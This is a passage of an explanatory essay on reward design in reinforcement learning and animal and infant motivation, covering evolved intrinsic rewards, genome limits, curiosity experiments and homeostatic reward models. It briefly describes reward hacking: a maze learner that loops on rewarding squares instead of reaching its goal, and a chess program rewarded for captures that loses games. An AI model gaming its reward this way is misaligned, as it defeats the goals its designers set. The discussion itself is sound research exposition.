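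The reward could depend on whether the learner had just eaten and on whether each box was open, closed or half-open, but not on the learner's location. A box was half-open for the one step when its food was exposed. Singh et al. tried 54,000 such reward functions. In one version of the experiment, the learner lived for 10,000 steps and food was always available. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes contained no food for the first half of its life.

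The search found these reward functions:

| Situation | Food throughout life | Food only in second half |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
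| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Both reward functions favor opening a box, which adds nothing to fitness by itself. In the second version, the learner gets a smaller penalty for opening one, −0.01 instead of −0.05. The smaller penalty still encourages opening boxes because the learner cannot end its life early to escape the penalties, so only the differences between rewards affect which behavior is best. During the foodless half of its life, the learner "plays" with the boxes and learns the way to them, so it can start eating as soon as food appears.

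In both versions, this learner ate more over its life than a learner given the best reward based on meals alone. That meals-only reward also included a small penalty for being hungry. The learner's estimates start near 0, so the penalty makes actions it has tried look slightly worse than untried ones, and it explores more. Learners that received a reward of 0 for hunger didn't get this effect and did much worse.

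*Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) reports a similar comparison on 30 sampled environments. A simple handwritten reward based on fitness led to a total fitness of 11,847, and a reward function found by exhaustive search led to 13,374, about 13 percent more. Dabney and Barto's own method starts with a random reward function and changes it a little after each lifetime, in the direction that raises fitness. After 30 lifetimes it had produced a reward function that scored 13,833, about 17 percent more than the simple reward, so the simple reward was already fairly good.

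Singh et al. and Dabney and Barto disagree about why the better rewards help. In Singh et al.'s experiment, the learner with the best reward function ran back and forth between the boxes, while the one with the best meals-only reward mostly waited beside one of them. Singh et al. argue that running is the better strategy because the other box is usually less than 10 steps away and an open box takes 10 steps to close on average. Dabney and Barto argue for waiting. They calculate a 0.684 chance that the nearby box closes before the learner could reach the other one, although their formula and distances give about 0.57. Neither argument settles which strategy is better in every layout, since the boxes are 5 steps apart in some and 15 in others.

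Learners with Dabney and Barto's reward function gained their advantage early in life and later ate at a lower rate than learners with the other two rewards. So when life is short, a reward function can help by speeding up learning, even if it doesn't lead to the best behavior in the end.

### A forager that can't see its food

The second simulation gives the learner a more serious handicap. A bird lives on a 3 by 3 grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random. The bird can see the worm only when they are on the same square. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

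This learner builds a model of its environment and uses it to plan. When planning, it wrongly treats its current observation as containing everything relevant, so it ignores which corridors it has recently checked. The model also predicts food in places where the bird has eaten before.

Singh et al. considered rewards of the form

r = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

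where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second term is close to 1 for something the bird hasn't done for a long time and 0 for something it did on the previous step. The search had to find the best weights β₁ and β₂.

Over 200 simulated lives, the bird averaged 1.086 worms per life when it was rewarded only for eating. It usually got stuck, because its faulty model gave it no reason to look elsewhere. A bird that moved at random averaged 60.51 worms. The best reward function had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing something the bird hadn't done recently, and with it the bird averaged 408.70 worms. The term for eating was still needed, since without it the bird would have had little reason to eat a worm when it found one.

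The reward for eating matches the fitness function exactly, yet it led to almost no eating. This is much stronger evidence than the boxes experiment provides that the best reward for a limited learner can differ from the goal the reward is meant to serve. But a better learner would also have helped. By a rough count, a bird that remembered which corridors it had just checked could eat a worm about every 9 steps, or more than 1,000 in its life. The exploration reward partly makes up for the bird's poor memory.

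The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh et al. quote, make the same point about people. If people fully understood how the world works, natural selection would favor those who wanted only to have as many descendants as possible. Since they don't, it favors those who want food and sex for their own sake.

Singh et al. therefore distinguish their rewards from *shaping rewards*, which engineers add to guide a learner through the early stages of a task. Shaping rewards in the strict sense leave the best possible policy unchanged, and their influence disappears as the learner gains experience. The bird has to explore all its life, so it needs a reward whose influence lasts.

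### Degrees of directness

Singh et al. use these results as evidence for the continuum between extrinsic and intrinsic rewards described earlier. Even sex, which is near the extrinsic end, only predicts evolutionary success, because it doesn't always lead to surviving offspring. Barto compares this to the way a secondary reward predicts primary reward. A primary reward exists because it predicted reproduction for the learner's ancestors.

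The continuum also explains why curiosity seems internal. An animal's memory and expectations work much the same way wherever it is born, but the location of food varies. Evolution can therefore attach a reward to surprise or novelty more easily than to a particular place. Barto adds that one principle is unlikely to explain every kind of intrinsic motivation, because the best reward depends on the tasks the learner will face.

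The experiments are weaker evidence about how such rewards first arise. Singh et al. describe exploration and play as "emergent", but they chose what the reward could depend on. They included the time since an action was last taken because they could see that a bird in this position would need to keep exploring. The search then found how much weight to give it. The simulations show that selection would favor a reward for exploration once one was available, but evolution also had to produce a nervous system that could compute it.

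### Evolution as the designer

The reply therefore works well against the complaint about location, but is much weaker against the complaint that a designer has done part of the thinking. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) draws the parallel that engineers provide the reward function in AI research and evolution provides it in biology. Theories that derive reward from bodily needs have the same gap, because they rely on evolution to explain why the body aims for one temperature or blood-sugar level and not another. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, notes that nature doesn't define a reward function for organisms, so evolution must have produced their preferences.

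If hints in the reward count as cheating, animals cheat more than game-playing programs such as AlphaZero. Sutton and Barto advise engineers to use the reward to specify what they want, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces but lose the game. AlphaZero's reward for winning follows this advice, whereas an animal's rewards for eating, mating and exploring are all hints about how to reproduce.

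Singh et al. still consider Sutton and Barto's advice sound for engineers. Their own reward functions contain useful hints only because a long search tested which hints worked. Dabney and Barto found a plausible hint that fails. In a small maze, they computed the best achievable value of every square and used those values as rewards. The values are a nearly complete guide to the goal, since a learner can step to the neighboring square with the highest value. But as rewards, they worked no better than random negative numbers. The learner apparently found a loop of squares that kept giving it rewards and stayed there instead of going to the goal.

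Evolution, unlike an engineer, has no purpose. The researchers' choice of fitness function obscures this difference in the simulations. Engineers who automate reward design also choose a fitness function. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses almost the same formula as Singh et al., with a fitness function that may come from a human operator. In *R²E* (2026), a language model combines and mutates the two best reward functions so far to produce a new one. Such methods save people from writing the reward function, but someone usually still has to decide what counts as success.

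Evolution's lack of purpose makes no difference to the charge of hidden design work, because the useful information still comes from outside the animal's own experience. It matters more to the charge that a learner pursues somebody else's goals. A robot that fetches coffee does what its owner wants, but a rat looking for food isn't carrying out anyone else's wishes, because evolution doesn't want anything.

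The strongest reason to doubt the parallel is that an animal inherits one reward function for its whole life, whereas engineers wrote separate rewards for racing in Gran Turismo and for Dota 2, each for a task they already knew. Evolution couldn't fit a particular rat's reward to the place where it would be born. In the boxes experiment, the best reward function encouraged the learner to open boxes but couldn't encode which corners they were in. An evolved reward can encode what many generations had in common, and the animal has to learn everything else.

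This is a difference of degree. A chatbot's reward model scores answers to a huge range of requests, so it is more like an inherited reward than a game score is. Automated searches can also produce fairly general rewards. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers learned a reward function over many lifetimes and found that it also helped other kinds of learners and worked when the environment's dynamics changed. The parallel is therefore reasonable when the engineer's reward has to work across many tasks, but unfair to animals when it spells out the steps of a single task.

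### How much fits in a genome

The size of the genome limits how much design work evolution can pass on. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, estimates this limit for humans. The genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, and can hold at most about 1 gigabyte of information. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, for a total of about 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would take

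10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

Specifying every connection in a human brain would take roughly half a million times more information than the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and its genome can specify all of them. The human genome has to contain rules for growing a brain instead. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbors" describes a grid of any size. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) uses artificial neural networks to study how a small genome can specify a large circuit that works with little or no learning.

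The genome is too small to store the right action for every situation, but its size restricts the reward function much less, because a reward function can be far shorter than the behavior it leads to. In the boxes experiment, the whole table of rewards fits on a few lines, while the learner needs separate estimates for every square and every action. A gigabyte would hold a longer reward function than any engineer has written by hand. So a human has to learn a lot, but evolution has plenty of room to put hints in the reward function.

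Zador also argues that evolution supplies much more than rewards. A colt can walk within hours of birth and a spider is born ready to hunt, which leaves little time for learning. Different species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and young raised by mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behavior comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms.

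If this is right, the comparison with AlphaZero changes again. AlphaZero's network started with random connections, and its designers supplied the rules of the game and a search method. A newborn animal's brain has wiring that natural selection has tested, by Zador's estimate, on countless quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. Zador describes evolution as an outer loop of optimization and each animal's learning as an inner loop. On that view, training an artificial network covers both loops, so comparing all of it with what one animal learns in its life would be misleading.

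Inherited and learned abilities often work together. Young rats form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make such maps is inborn, but each rat has to learn its own surroundings. Similarly, a fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees and learn where the fruit grows. Singh et al. found the same split between what is inherited and what is learned in the boxes experiment, but evolution can also build useful knowledge into perception and movement without using a reward function.

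### Must the inner reward be a single number?

Barto's reply moves the source of reward into the animal but still assumes that the learner receives a single number. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* questions this assumption and two others. The word "dogma" alludes to a 1951 essay by the philosopher W. V. Quine and is harsher than Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan intend. They think the reward hypothesis has been very productive and want researchers to treat it with more care, but they would drop the other two dogmas entirely.

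One of those two is the "environment spotlight". Reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, which specifies how likely each next situation and reward is, given the current situation and action. It has no comparable model of an agent, so Singh et al. put hunger, memory and the critic in an "internal environment". This helps explain why Barto's reply can sound evasive to critics.

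The other is the habit of treating learning as a search for a solution, after which learning can stop. A program that has mastered a board game may have nothing left to learn, but the bird in the second experiment must keep exploring all its life. Abel and colleagues suggest studying learning as continual adaptation instead.

In their discussion of the reward hypothesis, Abel and colleagues describe a goal as a set of preferences among possible outcomes. A reward function "captures" the goal if ranking agents by expected return gives the same order as ranking them by those preferences. This is possible only under the five conditions described earlier. The paper questions the first condition, that every pair of outcomes can be ranked, by citing the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball; it has to be greater in some respect, such as length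 or mass. They recommend considering other ways to describe goals, such as constraints, logical statements and attitudes to risk.

Evolutionary success has a single measure, the number of descendants, but that doesn't imply that the brain has a single reward signal. The framework of Singh et al. searches only among reward functions for one learner, so it couldn't show that a bird does better with separate signals for singing and for deciding when to practice, as Byrnes proposed. Barto allows that an organism may contain many learners, each with its own reward signal, and that something would then have to settle conflicts between them. He also says that the reward function accounts for only part of an animal's motivation and that built-in behaviors supply another part.

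## What does a human infant find rewarding from birth?

A newborn can't say what it likes, so researchers infer its rewards from what it clings to, sucks to get or looks at. Primary rewards are easier to separate from secondary ones in newborns than in older infants, because newborns have had almost no time to learn that one thing predicts another.

### Beyond hunger and thirst

According to Singh et al., the American psychologist Clark Hull held that in animals and people, a shortage of something the body needs creates a drive, such as hunger or thirst, and whatever reduces the drive acts as a primary reward. He also counted sex and the avoidance of pain as primary drives, and thought all other motives were learned from these. A baby, for instance, would come to love its mother because she kept appearing together with milk. Hull's theory dominated research on motivation in the late 1930s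 and the 1940s, according to the psychology guide *competence motivation*.

Some of the evidence against Hull was that animals eagerly eat things that do nothing obvious for their bodily needs, and that they prefer some tastes to others from early infancy. Other evidence came from animals that worked for no food, like the rats that crossed an electrified grid to explore. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would spend hours on mechanical puzzles without getting anything for it. His paper was apparently the first to use the phrase "intrinsically motivated".

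Exploring keeps its appeal when it stops leading to food. That appeal would fade if exploring were a secondary reward, valued only because it had often led to food, as a follower of Hull could argue. Experimenters can also use the chance to explore as a reward for teaching an animal something else. Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist who studied curiosity, added that exploration begins so soon after birth that it is unlikely to derive from hunger, thirst, pain or fear.

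Robert Butler found that adult monkeys in a dimly lit box would open a door hour after hour just to look out. *The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958) reports that a three-day-old monkey did much the same within its first half hour of testing.

### Food, warmth and touch

Harlow was raising newborn monkeys on bottles when he noticed that they clung to the folded diapers on their cage floors and threw tantrums when someone took the cloth away for washing. He wondered whether touch, as well as milk, might matter to an infant's love for its mother.

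Harlow gave each of eight newborn monkeys two artificial mothers. One was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and soft terry cloth, and the other was made of bare wire mesh. Four infants got their milk from the cloth mother and four from the wire one. Harlow recorded how much time they spent on each mother over 165 days.

Both groups spent far more time on the cloth mother. The infants that drank from the wire mother lost interest in her as they grew older, whereas Hull's theory predicts that repeated feeding would make her more attractive. When Harlow frightened the infants with a moving toy bear, they preferred the cloth mother regardless of which mother had fed them.

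Four other monkeys had no artificial mother until they were 250 days old, when they received a cloth one and a wire one. By then they were eating solid food, and neither mother gave milk. At first they screamed and kept as far away as they could. Within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother and less than an hour and a half on the wire one. The cloth mother had therefore become attractive without ever feeding them.

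The experiment shows that a monkey's attachment to its mother doesn't have to come from food. Harlow believed the same was true of human infants, but he chose monkeys partly because human newborns can't move well enough for such tests. The experiment doesn't rule out food as a reward, since the infant monkeys still went to the wire mother to drink. It also provides little evidence about warmth, because Harlow heated both mothers.

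### Faces and voices

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, suggest that infants may start life with a small set of biases, such as seeking out faces and speech. The evidence for voices is fairly direct. In a 1980 experiment by Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer, newborns changed the rhythm of their sucking to hear a recording of their own mother instead of another woman. They acted to get the sound, which is better evidence of a reward than listening alone would be. But a fetus can hear its mother, so the newborns may have learned to prefer her voice before birth. They could have inherited a liking for voices, or just for familiar sounds.

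Harlow wrote that newborn monkeys and humans at first pay little attention to their mothers' faces. Later experimenters found that human newborns turn to follow simple face-like patterns, so he was probably wrong about humans. In 1991 John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that a crude inborn mechanism directs newborns toward anything with the rough layout of a face, and that a separate system then learns what faces look like in detail.

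Experience can strongly affect which faces an infant prefers. One of Harlow's monkeys was born a month early, before Harlow had designed a face for its cloth mother, so the mother's head was a plain wooden ball. After 180 days Harlow gave this monkey two mothers with painted faces. It kept turning the heads around until it could see only the blank side, and later it pulled them off.

### Making things happen

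In 1959 the psychologist Robert White proposed that people have a basic motive, which he called "effectance", to have an effect on their surroundings. If White was right, an infant should enjoy shaking a rattle partly because its own movement makes the noise.

One of the earliest experiments to look for this in infants was Philippe Rochat and Tricia Striano's, from 1999. *Computational models of the emergence of self-exploration in 2-month-old infants* (Spisak, Benad and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. Rochat and Striano gave 20 newborns and 20 two-month-olds a pacifier that measured how hard they pressed it with their mouths. A press above 0.1 pounds per square inch produced a sound. In one condition the pitch depended on the pressure, so the infant could control it, and in the other the pitch was random. The nine-minute session began and ended with a silent phase, and the two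 conditions alternated in between.

When the two-month-olds could control the pitch, they made more presses just strong enough to trigger a sound, between 0.1 and 0.125 pounds per square inch. Their presses above the threshold were also gentler on average. The newborns showed no such difference between the two conditions.

The result suggests that two-month-olds can detect how a sound depends on their own movements. As Spisak and colleagues note, researchers still disagree about whether this counts as voluntary action or an understanding of cause. It is also unclear whether the infants found control rewarding. They could cause a sound in both conditions, and lighter pressing isn't obviously a sign of greater enjoyment. Learners often try harder briefly when a reward stops, and some researchers have seen infants do this after losing control of an event. Rochat and Striano didn't report this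 in the final silent phase.

The newborns' behavior also doesn't prove that they are indifferent to causing things. They may not remember the last few sounds well enough to notice the pattern, and Spisak and colleagues' simulations support this explanation.

### Neither too simple nor too complex

Kidd and colleagues wanted to know what holds an infant's attention when faces, voices and other special attractions are absent. They showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a series of animated boxes. Each box opened repeatedly, sometimes revealing a toy. The chance of seeing the toy varied between series, and an eye tracker ended the series when the infant looked away for one second.

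To measure how surprising each event was, the researchers used a statistical model that counted what had happened so far. For example, if the toy had been there all four times, the model gave it a 5 in 6 chance of being there the next time. The surprise of an event with probability p, in bits, is

surprise = −log₂ p

so seeing the toy again would carry about 0.26 bits, and an empty box about 2.6 bits. The infants were most likely to look away at events with very low or very high surprise. They looked away least at around 1.25 bits, which corresponds to an event with a probability of about 0.42.

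In this experiment, each standard step in how extreme an event was, measured by the square of its surprise, raised the chance of looking away by only about 5 percent, and the result was barely statistically significant. In a second experiment, 30 infants watched three boxes, each with a different toy that popped out, and the comparable increase was about 31 percent.

A later paper by the same group, *The Goldilocks Effect in Infant Auditory Attention*, explains that "simple" and "complex" depend on what the infant already knows, so a box that is too complex at first could become too simple within days. *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* (Wu, Blanchard and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in rhesus monkeys that received no reward for watching one event over another. This makes an inherited tendency more plausible, although both species could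 also have learned that moderately surprising things are worth watching.

### Looking where there is something to learn

A preference for moderate surprise may be a rough way of finding things to learn from. Poli, Serino and colleagues, in *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning* (2020), tried to measure learning directly. They showed 50 eight-month-olds a shape that appeared in the middle of a screen, disappeared, and came back in one of four quadrants. In each sequence, the shape came back in one particular quadrant 60, 80 or 100 percent of the time.

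At the start, each quadrant has a 25 percent chance. Suppose the shape appears at the top left, and an ideal learner raises its estimate for that quadrant to 40 percent and lowers the others to 20. The *information gain* measures how much the whole set of estimates has changed:

gain = sum over quadrants of p(new) × log₂[p(new) / p(old)]

Here the gain is about 0.08 bits. If the shape appears at the top left again, the estimate rises to 50 percent and the gain is only about 0.03 bits. If the shape appears there ten times in a row and then somewhere else, that last appearance is very surprising, at about 3.8 bits, but it changes the estimates so little that the gain is again about 0.03 bits. It would therefore excite a learner that seeks surprise but not one that seeks information.

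Information gain predicted how the infants looked better than the other measures Poli and colleagues compared. Surprise and the overall predictability of the sequence had smaller effects. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (de Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025) combined data from these infants with data from 40 tested later. Infants again looked longer when there was more to learn, while surprise had no detectable effect. They also looked at the shape about 180 milliseconds faster when it appeared in the likely quadrant, so they had evidently learned where to expect it.

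The researchers tested the IQ of 60 of these children at age three and a half. In the analysis they had registered in advance, which looked for a straight-line relationship, they found no link between infant curiosity and later IQ. They did find one with a more flexible model, which accounted for 22 percent of the variation in IQ, but it was mostly among the 20 children who had been the most sensitive to information as infants. That group is too small to establish that early curiosity makes children more intelligent.

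### Information that is likely to be useful

Infants sometimes prefer familiar objects to new ones. In 1988 Michael Hunter and Elinor Ames proposed that an infant's interest in an object first rises as the object becomes familiar, then falls. The rise is odd if infants look in order to learn, because they normally learn less from each look than from the one before.

In 2025 Karni, Mattar and colleagues, in *A Rational Information Gathering Account of Infant Habituation*, offered an explanation, based on work at Princeton and two other universities. They propose that

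value of looking = gain × need

where gain is how much the infant would learn, and need is how often it can expect to meet the object again. Learning about a stranger on a bus is less useful than learning about someone who visits every day. An infant can't know who will come back, but it can guess from how often it has already seen them.

The two factors change in opposite directions. Suppose an infant starts by expecting six pictures to be equally likely and then sees one of them n times in a row. Karni and colleagues' simplified formula puts the chance of seeing it next at (n + 1)/(n + 6), which rises from 0.17 to 0.29 after one sighting and 0.38 after two. If the gain is 1 for the first look and falls by 20 percent with each later look, the value of looking, which is the product of the two factors, rises from 0.17 to 0.24 after two sightings and then falls to 0.15 after six.

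This would explain why infants sometimes prefer familiar things first and new things later. It also predicts that ten short encounters should increase an infant's interest more than one look lasting as long as all ten combined. But several experiments have failed to find the early preference for the familiar, so the theory may explain something that happens only in certain conditions.

Karni and colleagues also apply their model to the experiment with boxes, but it fits less closely there. Their model tracks how familiar an object is, whereas Kidd and colleagues measured how surprising each event was. An empty box can be very surprising because the toy is so familiar. Karni and colleagues report no new experiments and assume that learning is valuable to the infant, so their paper can't show whether infants have a built-in reward for learning.

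### Attention without reward

None of these looking experiments measured a reward signal. An infant might look longer at a picture because it enjoys looking, because an inborn reflex turns its eyes there, or because the picture takes longer to process. A security camera with a motion detector turns toward whatever moves without any reward.

Total looking time can also miss a response. Yeung, Denison and Johnson (2016), in *Infants' Looking to Surprising Events*, showed infants aged 8 to 11 months a colored ball coming out of a container in which none, half or all of the balls were that color. The infants looked at the whole scene for about as long in each case, even when a ball of that color should have been impossible. But a more detailed analysis of their eye movements showed that the likelihood of the event affected how long they looked at particular parts of the scene.

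To show that information is rewarding, an experimenter would need evidence that it strengthens the action that produced it. For example, an infant might learn to turn its head left to make an informative picture appear, and stop turning when the picture no longer came. The studies of newborns who changed their sucking to hear their mothers, and of the young monkey that kept opening a door, come closer to providing this evidence than studies of infants who keep watching a screen.

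Even a positive result at eight months wouldn't show whether the reward was primary. By that age, an infant has had plenty of chances to learn that the sound of a jar opening means food. Information could have become a secondary reward because it so often helped the infant get something else. The three-day-old monkey makes this less likely for looking around in general, but it doesn't show whether human newborns are rewarded for improving their predictions.

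### Other people's attention

Parents often feel that their babies want attention for its own sake. In the "still-face" experiment, which Edward Tronick and colleagues published in 1978, a mother plays with her infant, then suddenly stops responding and keeps her face blank. Infants only a few months old usually try to get her to respond, then turn away.

This is good evidence that the infant wants something from its mother, but she has taken away her smile, her voice and the infant's ability to make her react, all at once. Attention may be a reward in its own right, or it may be attractive because it brings these other rewards.

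De Boer and colleagues describe a study of infants and caregivers during six minutes of free play. Pointing that got a spoken reply from the caregiver predicted better vocabulary later, while gestures that got no spoken reply were associated with worse vocabulary. So attention seems to help infants learn words, but this doesn't show that they point because they find attention rewarding. They might want the object, or want to know what it is called.

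### A small teacher inside the brain

If infants inherit a reward for attention, some part of the brain has to recognize when another person is paying attention. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Steven Byrnes, who gave the earlier example of the young songbird, offers a hypothesis about how the brain handles this kind of problem. He divides the brain into a part that mostly learns and a part that steers the learning. The steering part is centered on the hypothalamus and brainstem, small structures deep in the brain, and contains circuits shaped by evolution that compute the primary rewards. The learning part includes the cortex, the large folded outer layer, which begins life without useful knowledge, like an untrained neural network.

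On this view, all human desires, including the desires for friendship and justice, come directly or indirectly from the steering part. Byrnes supports this with the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns how a game works and plans its moves. If its reward were always 0, it would keep acting at random and would never develop a concern for others. This shows that a system like MuZero needs a reward, but not that the brain works like MuZero or that the reward has to come from the hypothalamus.

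More specific evidence comes from rodents, in which researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and social behavior. Byrnes expects humans to have similar cells. But such cells could trigger a behavior without rewarding the learner for it, so finding them doesn't establish that they compute rewards. Byrnes also argues from the philosopher David Hume's claim that no one can work out what they ought to do from facts alone. By this argument, a cortex that only predicted sensory input could give an infant knowledge of many facts but no desires. Some philosophers reject Hume's claim, as Byrnes acknowledges.

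The main scientific dispute is whether the cortex starts from scratch. The neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly agrees that it does and cites Morton and Johnson's work on faces as evidence. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think evolution built specialized knowledge into the mind, and Byrnes counts them as likely opponents. Zador's burrowing mice show that animals inherit complex behavior but don't settle the dispute, because the inherited circuits could be outside the cortex.

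The rewards an infant could inherit depend on whether its cortex starts with some knowledge of people. If it does, evolution could attach a reward to being noticed by a person. Otherwise, the inherited circuits have no concept of a person to use and would have to rely on simple clues, such as a gentle touch, a voice or the rough layout of a face.

Curiosity poses a different problem for Byrnes's account. How much an infant can learn from an event depends on what it already expects, and the learning part of the brain holds those expectations. To calculate a reward for learning, the steering part would therefore need a signal from the cortex, such as a measure of how wrong the cortex's latest predictions were.

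## Can a machine derive reward from its own bodily needs?

Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar near target levels. Some of this takes no learning, as when a cold animal shivers. But a hungry animal has to learn where food is and how to get it. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning* computes the reward signal from the state of the body. An ordinary learning algorithm then uses that signal to learn which actions bring the body back to its targets.

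### Reward as a fall in drive

Hull had proposed that whatever reduces a drive is rewarding, but without a way to calculate how rewarding. The computational neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin supplied one. Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, start with a list H of internal variables h₁, h₂ and so on, such as energy and water. Each has a target, h₁\*, h₂\* and so on. The *drive* is a single number for how far the body is from all its targets:

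D(H) = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m control how steeply the drive rises. If an event such as a meal changes the internal variables by K, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

For example, suppose energy is the only variable, its target is 100, and a meal adds 20. With n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the squared distance from the target.

| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
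|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 80 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 100 | 0 | 400 | −400 |

The meal is three times as rewarding at an energy level of 60 as at 80, and at 100 it is a punishment because it pushes energy past the target. The designer did not have to specify these values.

The same formula makes the learner cautious. When its energy is 60, a guaranteed meal of 20 earns 1,200. A coin flip between no meal and a meal of 40 gives the same food on average but earns either 0 or 1,600, which averages 800.

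These effects depend on the exponents. If the drive were the plain distance from the target, a meal would earn 20 at an energy of either 60 or 80. Squared distance does not let one need weaken another, as happens in real animals when thirst makes them work less for food or hunger suppresses sexual behavior. Keramati and Gutkin get this effect when n is larger than m and m is larger than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, a meal at an energy of 60 still earns 1,200 if the animal has enough water, but only about 613 if its water is also 40 below target.

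### Why the rewards add up

In the example, two meals take the learner from 60 to 100 and earn 1,200 + 400 = 1,600, which is exactly the drive it started with. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step, the undiscounted rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ) = D₀ − Dₙ

where n now counts the steps. Every drive in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last remain.

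Rewarding a learner for gaining energy and punishing it for losing energy prevents one kind of reward hacking. Dabney and Barto's maze learner apparently found a loop of squares that kept giving it reward. But a learner that starves and then eats until it is back at the same energy level earns no net reward, because the punishment for starving cancels the reward for eating.

An undiscounted learner also has no reason to avoid starving on the way. Suppose its energy first drops from 60 to 20, a level at which a real animal might die, and four meals then bring it to 100. The rewards are −4,800, 2,800, 2,000, 1,200 and 400, which again add up to 1,600.

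Discounting solves this problem. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, prove that for any route that ends at the target,

return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Since D₀ is fixed, the route with the highest return also has the lowest discounted total drive, so maximizing reward and keeping the body stable are the same task. With a discount of 0.9, the direct route has a return of 1,560 and the detour about 477.

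Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards. But the problem arises only because they define reward as a change in drive. If the reward at each step were minus the current drive, a learner with a fixed lifespan would avoid the detour without any discounting. Their definition does have a practical advantage. When Yoshida et al. (2021) compared several homeostatic rewards in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, the change in drive worked best.

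### Which animal findings the model reproduces

Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a distinctive cue before each daily injection of alcohol. Their temperature dropped on the first day, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

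Hull's theory doesn't easily explain this, because a rat at its normal temperature has no drive to reduce. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, a learner that sees the cue can start warming up or do nothing. Warming up moves the learner away from its target temperature at first but prevents a larger deviation later. This brings more total reward, so the learner comes to choose it. The simulated choice was all or nothing, though, and the smooth learning curve is an average over 500 learners. *Gradual proactive regulation of body state by reinforcement learning of homeostasis* criticizes existing models for lacking a mechanism that adjusts the response gradually.

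Another old objection to Hull is that food injected into a vein reduces hunger but isn't rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin answer that the brain computes the reward from an estimate of K based on taste and smell, without waiting for digestion. They tested this against a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight to the stomach in the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and stopped when they had drunk enough, while the second group never switched. Simulated learners did the same, because water they couldn't taste had an estimated effect of zero. The estimate can also be wrong, which would explain why animals work for saccharin, a sweetener with no calories.

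Taste is probably not the only source of the estimate. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) cites a 2022 study in which mice learned to prefer drinks that rehydrated them better.

The model could also explain why Mollenauer's rats, which were trained hungry, slowed down as soon as they ran on a full stomach. Keramati and Gutkin propose that when the body's state changes, the brain multiplies all its stored values by the new drive divided by the old one. If a rat trained at an energy level of 60 and ran at 80, its values would immediately fall to a quarter of what they were. This shortcut is crude, since hunger would raise the value of water as well as food, but some researchers have argued that habits behave this way.

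Overeating is harder to explain. One comment in the reviews eLife published with the 2014 paper was that obesity and drug-taking seem to violate the theory's basic assumption. The paper models very tasty food by adding a bonus T to the reward. If T is 800, a meal at an energy of 100 gives a reward of −400 + 800 = 400, and the learner behaves as if its target were 120. This describes overeating but doesn't explain it, because the bonus isn't tied to any bodily need.

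### Simulated animals and robots

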